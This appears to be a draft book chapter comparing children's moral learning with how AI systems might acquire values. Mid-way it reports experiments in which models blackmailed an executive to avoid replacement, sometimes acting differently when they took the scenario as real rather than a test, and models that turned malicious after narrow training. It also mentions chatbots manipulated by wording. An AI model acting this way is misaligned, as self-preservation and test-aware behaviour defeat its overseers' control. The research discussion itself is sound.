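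Rosen and colleagues doubt that a single reward can represent moral norms well, because people give some norms priority over others. Their collection of 98 trolley-style tests ranks the norms explicitly. In one test, doing nothing lets five people die, pulling a switch kills three, and pushing a bystander kills one. If the designers rank avoiding personal violence above reducing deaths, avoiding violence counts 200 times as much. Pulling the switch then scores 0.997 on a scale from 0 to 1, and pushing scores 0.004. Standard methods for training programs to act safely had clear limitations on these tests. But the designers wrote the ranking themselves, and the tests don't show how anyone could learn it.

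### Where a language model's answers come from

Most people who now ask a machine for moral advice are using a language model, an AI system that developers train to predict text and then usually train further on feedback about its answers. Its apparent values have three main sources. (Whether they are really values is a separate dispute.)

- Text prediction. The developers adjust the model until it becomes good at guessing the next word in an enormous body of writing. Novels, advice columns and court judgements are full of praise and blame, so a model that predicts them well must encode a good deal about what people approve of. It encodes what racists and swindlers approve of too.
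- Human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the model to produce answers that this program scores highly. Like inverse reinforcement learning, the method infers a reward from human choices, but the choices are between finished answers.
- Written principles. The AI company Anthropic described a method in 2022 in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and then helps to judge which answers follow them best.

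An earlier system, Delphi, learned more directly, from a large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released it in 2021. It could classify ignoring a friend's phone call as normally rude but acceptable during a meeting. Users soon found that they could get it to rate terrible acts as acceptable by adding a phrase such as "if it makes everyone happy". Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed early on that a system could match many human judgements and still be easily misled by wording.

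Julia Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish performance from competence. A model performs well if it gives acceptable answers, and is competent if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. A well-known dilemma and its usual answer may appear many times in a model's training data, so researchers need unfamiliar cases and cases in which a small change should alter the answer. Piaget's broken cups raised a similar problem, since a child could give the expected answer for more than one reason.

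*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that the models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did, and that many gave different advice when the researchers reworded a question without changing what was at stake. The evidence suggested that these biases came from the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

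So systems without a built-in moral grammar still treat doing and allowing differently. This slightly supports Nichols's side, because it suggests that the distinction can be learned from examples. But a language model trains on far more language than any child hears, and much of it discusses moral distinctions openly. Mikhail and Dwyer's argument was about how little evidence children have, so these models don't refute it. A fairer test would train a model on roughly the amount and kind of speech a four-year-old has heard and then ask it Turiel's questions.

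### What models state and what they do

Psychologists have to check what children do as well as what they say, and the same applies to language models. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen and colleagues compared the values that models endorsed with the actions they chose in particular situations, and often found a mismatch. However, the models chose these actions from a list, so the study still tested only how they answer questions.

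Giving a model something to do is a stronger test. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, describes an experiment that put models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In some scenarios, a model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Many did so at least some of the time, even after acknowledging in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical. One model did it more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test, much like the five-year-olds who were more generous when a classmate could see them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the experiment shows that stated principles can fail to control behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

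Training a model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour much more widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws without warning the user. Afterwards, some of the models gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and wrote that AI should enslave humans, although the extra training had mentioned neither.

The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but writing it no longer meant deceiving anyone. What carried over from training therefore seems to have depended on the act's meaning in context as well as the act itself. Hoffman, Grusec and Goodnow made a related point about discipline, that its effect depends on what the child thinks it is about.

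Aristotle would have expected practice in small dishonesties to affect a person's character, but it would be very odd for a programmer to favour enslaving humanity after a few weeks of careless work. Researchers at OpenAI later found that a modest amount of further training on good examples could largely undo the change in a model. This is convenient for developers. But if narrow training can remove a concern for others and a little more training can restore it, that concern is less stable than the lasting one children are supposed to acquire.

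<!-- Note for the editor: the researcher supplied no pages on language models. Everything from "Where a language model's answers come from" to the end (Anthropic's 2022 method, Delphi, Haas and colleagues 2026, Cheung and colleagues 2025, Shen and colleagues 2025, Lynch and colleagues 2025, Betley and colleagues 2025, and the OpenAI follow-up) rests on general knowledge. It gives no samples or effect sizes, and the titles, dates and findings need checking against the papers before publication. The objections to Cushman's theory follow a background page that may not be named. The toy-breaking, telling-off and marble-bag examples are illustrations, not findings. -->

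## Arguments over what a system without a body or a community could learn

A language model can explain why snatching is unfair, although it has never fallen over or lost a toy. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much more such a system could learn about morality. Some think that general learning could make it respond to people's welfare. Others think it would need human drives, a body that can be harmed, or a place in a community. Evidence from children can't settle this directly, because every child has had all three, but it does count against some of the arguments.

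### Learning ethics by predicting people

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) starts from how babies learn. A baby depends on the people around her, so she needs to predict what they will do. She predicts better if she works out what they want and believe, and better still if she can represent these things from their point of view as well as her own. Once she can do this, she has much of what ethical judgement requires, because she can estimate what matters to other people, whether an act was deliberate and who is trustworthy.

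Railton thinks a baby needs little to begin with besides curiosity and a readiness to trust people until they let her down. If she waited for proof that people were reliable, she would never have the experiences that could provide it.

Language systems already learn grammar from large amounts of text, without anyone programming the rules. Railton suggests that a machine could learn what matters ethically in a similar way, by watching people and working with them. He thinks it would need to model what others want and give their goals weight for their own sake, but it wouldn't need feelings. He points out that governments and companies can make commitments and follow norms without having feelings of their own.

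His evidence that people judge in this way includes informal polls of his students about runaway trolleys. About 80% favour pulling the switch and about 75% oppose pushing the man, which are the usual answers to Mikhail's two cases. Railton then changes the sidetrack so that it loops back to the main line, and only the body of the man standing on it stops the trolley. That man is a means of saving the five, so on a simple reading of Mikhail's principle of double effect the bystander should leave the switch alone. About 80% of the students still say the bystander should pull it.

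In another version, the bystander can stop the trolley by beckoning a man onto the track. The bystander never touches the man, but 60 to 70% of students say he should not beckon. Most students would also trust a roommate less after learning that he had pushed or beckoned someone to his death, but not if he had pulled either switch. Railton concludes that the students are partly asking what sort of person would do such a thing, and are drawing on a general understanding of people that a machine might also acquire. He calls the polls only suggestive.

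The clinical evidence is a problem for this view. Psychopaths can read other people's states of mind without being much moved by them, and a swindler needs an accurate model of his victims. A learner can therefore predict what others want without caring whether they get it, and Railton's machine would have to do both.

Railton has a partial answer. He notes that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing consequences, which suggests that ethical sensitivity and general intelligence develop together. He also argues that exploiting a community is easier than building one, and that groups whose members cooperate learn more. This may well be true of groups, but he accepts that an individual manipulator can still do well for a long time.

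### Teaching values in stages

Railton wants machines to "grow up socially". The engineer Ali Minai is more specific about timing. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), he proposes teaching values at every stage of training, at a level that suits what the system can do at the time. Parents similarly deal with tantrums long before they discuss honesty in business. Minai compares the usual order of training, with text prediction first and feedback afterwards, to civilising an adult raised by wolves, except that the model already has vast knowledge.

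Minai defines "bounded alignment" as behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. He accepts that even values learned this way may fail under stress or bad influence.

The two Iowa patients whose brains were injured in infancy reasoned less maturely about right and wrong than people injured as adults. This is only indirect evidence for early teaching, because the groups differed in when they were injured, not in the order of their lessons. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues (2023) tested the order more directly with small language models. Some models learned from the start which passages were acceptable, while others learned from everything and were corrected later. The first group produced less objectionable text. This supports Minai's view on timing, although a model can avoid offensive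 text without having any values.

Minai also doubts that teaching alone is enough. Language models lack the internal drives that animals have, such as hunger and curiosity, and he thinks that general intelligence requires drives. He wants designers to give future systems innate characteristics that make them easier to teach.

### Would a loving family be enough?

Scott Viteri argues in *Nature &lt; Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, training data and training procedure matter more than the hardware and the learning algorithm.

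Viteri thinks minds that work well tend to resemble one another. For example, image-recognition networks tend to form the same curve detectors. He extends this to values by imagining octopuses that invent modern AI. To do so, they would have needed computer factories and a world economy, and so some way for huge numbers of strangers to cooperate. He expects that they would by then have reasonably human values, and that similar pressures would eventually act on AI. He doesn't find this reassuring in the short term, because an AI might become powerful enough to kill people well before it became wise.

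The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that a rock raised by a loving family just sits there. When Viteri replied that he was talking about AI, not rocks, Byrnes described an AI program that wanders around the house until it finds a chess set, then spends the next ten years playing against itself. Living with a family would not give this program a human childhood. Children play with each other because they want to, and Byrnes thinks that this desire comes from the brain. To have a human childhood, the machine would need programmers to supply that desire, which would mean putting a good deal of nature into it.

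The two also discussed what a system would learn by watching a family on video and predicting what came next. Byrnes said it would learn to say "I'm hungry" when other people usually say it, and would learn to ignore any hunger signal of its own, because that signal wouldn't help it predict the video. He accepted that children don't need to be able to move, since quadriplegic children can grow up perfectly well. But he thought children have something that prediction from examples can't supply. Deaf children in Nicaragua, for instance, created a grammatical sign language that nobody had shown them.

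Viteri answered that programmers need to supply only a light framework. In what he calls the kindergarten phase, several language models would exchange messages while each learned to predict text. Honest and efficient communicators would do better, because the others would keep sharing useful information with them. Byrnes pointed out that the models would already have learned from human writing before this phase began. He also objected that he had known sociopaths who communicated more than most people.

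Byrnes's strongest example was an AI that works exactly like a sociopath's brain. It has a human-like body and a loving family, attends an ordinary school, and grows up to be a sociopath. Viteri largely accepted this and narrowed his claim, saying that nurture outweighs nature above some level of competence, though he had not yet identified that level. Byrnes replied that cruel people can be highly competent.

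Byrnes won most of this exchange, but he overstated the evidence about families. He cited Harris and twin studies for the view that, outside cases of serious abuse or neglect, antisocial personality is almost entirely independent of upbringing. But the studies of identical twins and adopted children suggest that ordinary parenting has some influence, and neither kind of study shows how a non-human learner would respond. Kochanska's work is more relevant. In it, gentle discipline seemed to strengthen conscience in fearful toddlers but not in fearless ones. If the effect of gentle discipline depends on temperament even among children, nobody should assume that it would work on a machine.

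### Imitating a trait and having it

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view to Byrnes in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that kindness and lectures about the golden rule work on children because of drives that human brains already have, and that an AI with a different design and origin would respond differently to the same upbringing. As a historical example, they say the Soviet attempt to create perfectly selfless citizens failed because human nature was less malleable than the planners thought.

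The Soviet example is weak because shortages and fear also gave people good reasons to look after themselves. But the general point fits the experiments on infants, since nobody has shown that adults can create a willingness to help from nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that training on human writing solves the problem. They say that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. This is plainly right about drunkenness, which is a condition of the body, but less obviously right about other traits. For example, someone who could imitate a French speaker in every conversation, on any subject, would be able to speak French.

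The argument depends on whether imitating concern for others well enough amounts to having it. A person can act drunk while sober, but anyone who imitates a French speaker well enough is speaking French. A good enough imitation might reproduce a kind person's judgements and actions, even in new situations. The remaining question is whether the system would also have that person's feelings and reasons for acting.

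*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) distinguishes a right action from a fitting response, which depends on the person's reasons. Giving money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is a fitting response, but giving the same money to look good is not. Aristotle made much the same distinction between doing a just act and doing it justly. Knoks and Slavkovik worry that a system trained by human feedback can justify its decisions only by reporting that they earned the most reward. Language models can now produce much fuller justifications, but it is often unclear whether the stated reason led to the answer, a doubt Haidt also raised about people.

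### Machines with something to lose

Other researchers think that caring about others has to start with having something at stake oneself. Living things have to keep conditions such as temperature and energy within safe limits, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, regard feelings as the mind's expression of how well this process is going. They propose machines that regulate themselves in a similar way, perhaps with bodies made of soft materials, and suggest that such machines might come to care about what they do.

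Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They say that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising emotions and performing the right reactions, and that this encourages sociopathic behaviour because it leaves out feeling. They argue that preventing this behaviour requires AI that is "artificially vulnerable".

In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable describes how designers might program an AI to treat certain internal variables as its health or integrity and to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio says that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

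In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested part of this proposal in simple simulations. In the first, one agent had access to food and its partner had none. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a one-in-ten chance of dropping at each step. The agent with the food could either eat, which restored its own energy, or pass the food, which restored its partner's. A run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

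The agent learned to reduce a quantity called drive, which works like a measure of discomfort. An agent's drive was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.00 when it was low. If only its own energy counted, feeding its partner gained it nothing. In some versions, the researchers linked the two:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Raising the partner's energy from low to high then reduced the total by about 1.5, half as much as the agent gained by feeding itself when its own energy was low.

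Without the link, the agent rarely passed food, even when it could observe that its partner's energy was low. With the link, it passed enough to sustain them both. A linked agent that couldn't observe its partner's energy passed food very often, while one that could observe it passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low. The same general pattern appeared when the agents had to carry food along a corridor or around an open field.

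This result counts against the simplest version of the vulnerability argument. All the agents had an internal state to protect, but that alone didn't make them help. Neither did knowing about the partner's need, which fits what Blair found in psychopaths and weakens the hope that modelling other minds will be enough. The agents helped because of the 0.5 weight, which the researchers chose. It plays the same role as the weight that Railton's machine has to give to other people's goals. The simulations don't show where such a weight could come from, or that an agent must itself be vulnerable to have one.

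In a further experiment, Yoshida and Man showed that an agent could learn to read its partner's state from five numbers that served as the partner's outward expression. The agent first learned how its own expressions corresponded to its own energy, then used this to interpret its partner's. In the corridor, linked agents that learned in this way kept both alive for an average of about 2,100 to 2,800 steps, compared with about 350 for unlinked agents. This resembles Hume's account of sympathy, which he thought works best between people who are alike, as both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way. A machine whose states were very unlike human ones couldn't rely on this method to understand a crying child, although people born unable to feel pain can recognise it in others by other means.

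One objection to vulnerable machines is that they might suffer. Novelli notes in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* that under many moral theories, an AI with phenomenal states (states that feel like something to be in) would have moral standing. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, partly because developers could copy a suffering system many times. A defender of vulnerable machines could reply that an integrity variable is only a number and need not hurt. But this reply undermines the argument for vulnerable machines, because if nothing hurts, the variable is an ordinary penalty and the complaint that present systems feel nothing applies to the new ones too.

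Another objection is that a machine built to preserve itself has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Crable makes the related point that threats may only teach an AI to avoid detection. A defender could answer that almost any goal gives a system some reason to keep running, and that language models with no body to protect have already resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being replaced. Children also want to protect themselves, and most learn to be kind. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a parent can carry a two-year-old who is hitting someone out of the room, and people might not have that advantage over a capable machine.

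### Would a shared world produce shared values?

The philosopher Joe Cruz thinks a body matters mainly because it puts a machine in the same world as everyone else. In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues against Nick Bostrom's claim that an AI could combine great intelligence with almost any goal. Cruz accepts that this is logically possible but thinks it unlikely in practice.

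In Cruz's view, the open-ended intelligence that people have depends on a body and its surroundings. A virtual body would count if the system perceived and thought as though it had a real one. Anything with such a body has limited resources, achieves more by working with others, and relies on tools, writing and customs that others have built up. It therefore has to deal with other agents, which raises questions of fairness, reciprocity and retribution. Cruz expects the values of AI systems to vary no more than human values do.

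But these conditions raise moral questions without determining the answers. Cruz himself lists conflict, deception and dividing the resource as ways to settle competing claims. The children in the cross-cultural studies all had bodies, limited resources and people to cooperate with, but they came to share in different ways. The Iowa patients grew up with the same advantages, yet acquired very little concern for others. Human values have also varied enough to include approval of slavery, so an AI whose values fell within the human range could still be dangerous.

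Cruz adds that an intelligence too far from human values would not seem like intelligence to us. That may be true, but a system can do a great deal of damage whether or not people consider it intelligent.

Joel Janhonen's *Socialisation approach to AI value acquisition* (2023), published in *AI and Ethics*, relies more on upbringing. He proposes that machines should acquire values through social influence, with a built-in receptiveness to it. Byrnes's point still partly holds, because someone has to build in the receptiveness. The machine also needs some way of choosing whom to learn from, as children do when they copy some people more than others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from its conversations, and within a day users had got it to post racist messages.

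Cruz accepts that a machine need not start out helpless or have parents. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks this early dependence matters a great deal in human life. Carers give time and resources to a child who can't repay them, and help the child develop goals of their own. Gopnik has suggested that anyone who built a truly autonomous machine would face a parent's problem of how to pass on values to someone who will later have to revise them. But she and her colleagues describe present language models as cultural technologies that give people access to what others have learned, more like writing or libraries than children.

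### Is human writing a kind of community?

On Gopnik's view, asking whether a language model has a community is rather like asking whether a library has one. Unlike a library, though, a model holds conversations with millions of people, which gives it more contact with people than any child has, and its developers alter it according to which answers people prefer.

Writing contains much of what children learn from the people around them, including praise, blame, gossip and apologies. In Heyes's terms, a model can learn from writers as well as about them, because their knowledge of norms affects what they write. One-way messages can also influence behavior. In House's experiments, a short video of a local adult changed how much children shared. Text may therefore be enough for learning what a community expects. But the children in those experiments already belonged to the community and had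 reasons to care what its adults approved of.

Belonging to a community involves more than knowing its rules. The three-year-olds who corrected a puppet treated the game as something that "we" play in a certain way. A language model can correct a user, and its developers can correct it, but a child who has waited for the truck can also demand his turn, which the other children owe him. Few people think they owe a language model anything. A model also learns from the writing of thousands of communities with conflicting norms, and can write as a member of any of them.

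Reciprocity between a language model and its users is also weak. If a boy grabs a girl's truck on Monday, she may refuse to play with him on Tuesday. Many conversations with a language model, by contrast, leave no lasting trace in the model. Developers have begun to add memory, though, and longer working relationships would come closer to the apprenticeships that Railton imagines. Concern for others also doesn't require reciprocity, since parents care for newborns who can do nothing for them in return.

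It is harder to judge whether a model can learn moral values from sanctions. Bad ratings during training change a model, much as a telling-off may change how a child behaves, but there is no good evidence that the model feels anything when it is rated. Railton could reply that fines change how companies behave even though a company feels nothing, but companies employ people who mind losing money or going to prison. The studies of psychopathy link weaker feeling to weaker concern, but nobody knows whether the link would hold for something that isn't human.

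A model trained on text has learned a great deal about human communities without having much of a place in one. Whether it needs such a place to learn moral values depends on which mechanism is thought to produce moral learning.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Do present systems have it? | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Examples, and some way of choosing whom to copy | Yes for examples. Developers do most of the choosing | Yudkowsky and Soares deny that imitating a trait gives a system the trait. Viteri expects training to matter more than design |
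| Discipline and talk | Correction that links an act to its victim, and a learner who minds | They get correction. Nobody has shown that they mind | Minai thinks the correction comes too late. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that feedback teaches reasons |
| Shared practice | Repeated activity with partners who can hold each other to it | Partly, when they work with people on long tasks | Railton thinks machines could learn as apprentices. Byrnes says that children join in because they already want to |
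| Emotion | Being moved by what happens to others | They can describe and perform it. There is no agreed sign that they feel it | Christov-Moore and colleagues consider feeling necessary. Railton does not |
| Bodily experience | A body that can come to harm, or an internal state that works like one | Language models have no such body. Simulated agents can have such a state | Cruz thinks full intelligence needs a body, real or virtual. Viteri thinks a physical one is probably irrelevant |
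| The learner's own reasoning | Ideas of harm, intention and fairness, and some concern to reason from | They use the ideas well in many cases. The concern is in doubt | Railton expects general learning to produce ethical sensitivity. Byrnes thinks that motives have to come from the design |

<!-- Note for the editor: no page was supplied for Gopnik, Janhonen (2023), Korbak and colleagues (2023), Metzinger (2021) or Microsoft's Tay. The sentences on them rest on general knowledge and need checking before publication. Man and Damasio (2019) and Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) were available only as abstracts, and Novelli only as an excerpt. The comments beneath Viteri's post carry no speaker names in the copy supplied; Byrnes is identified from the post's addendum and the run of the exchange. The replies to the suffering and self-preservation objections are argued here and attributed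 to nobody. -->
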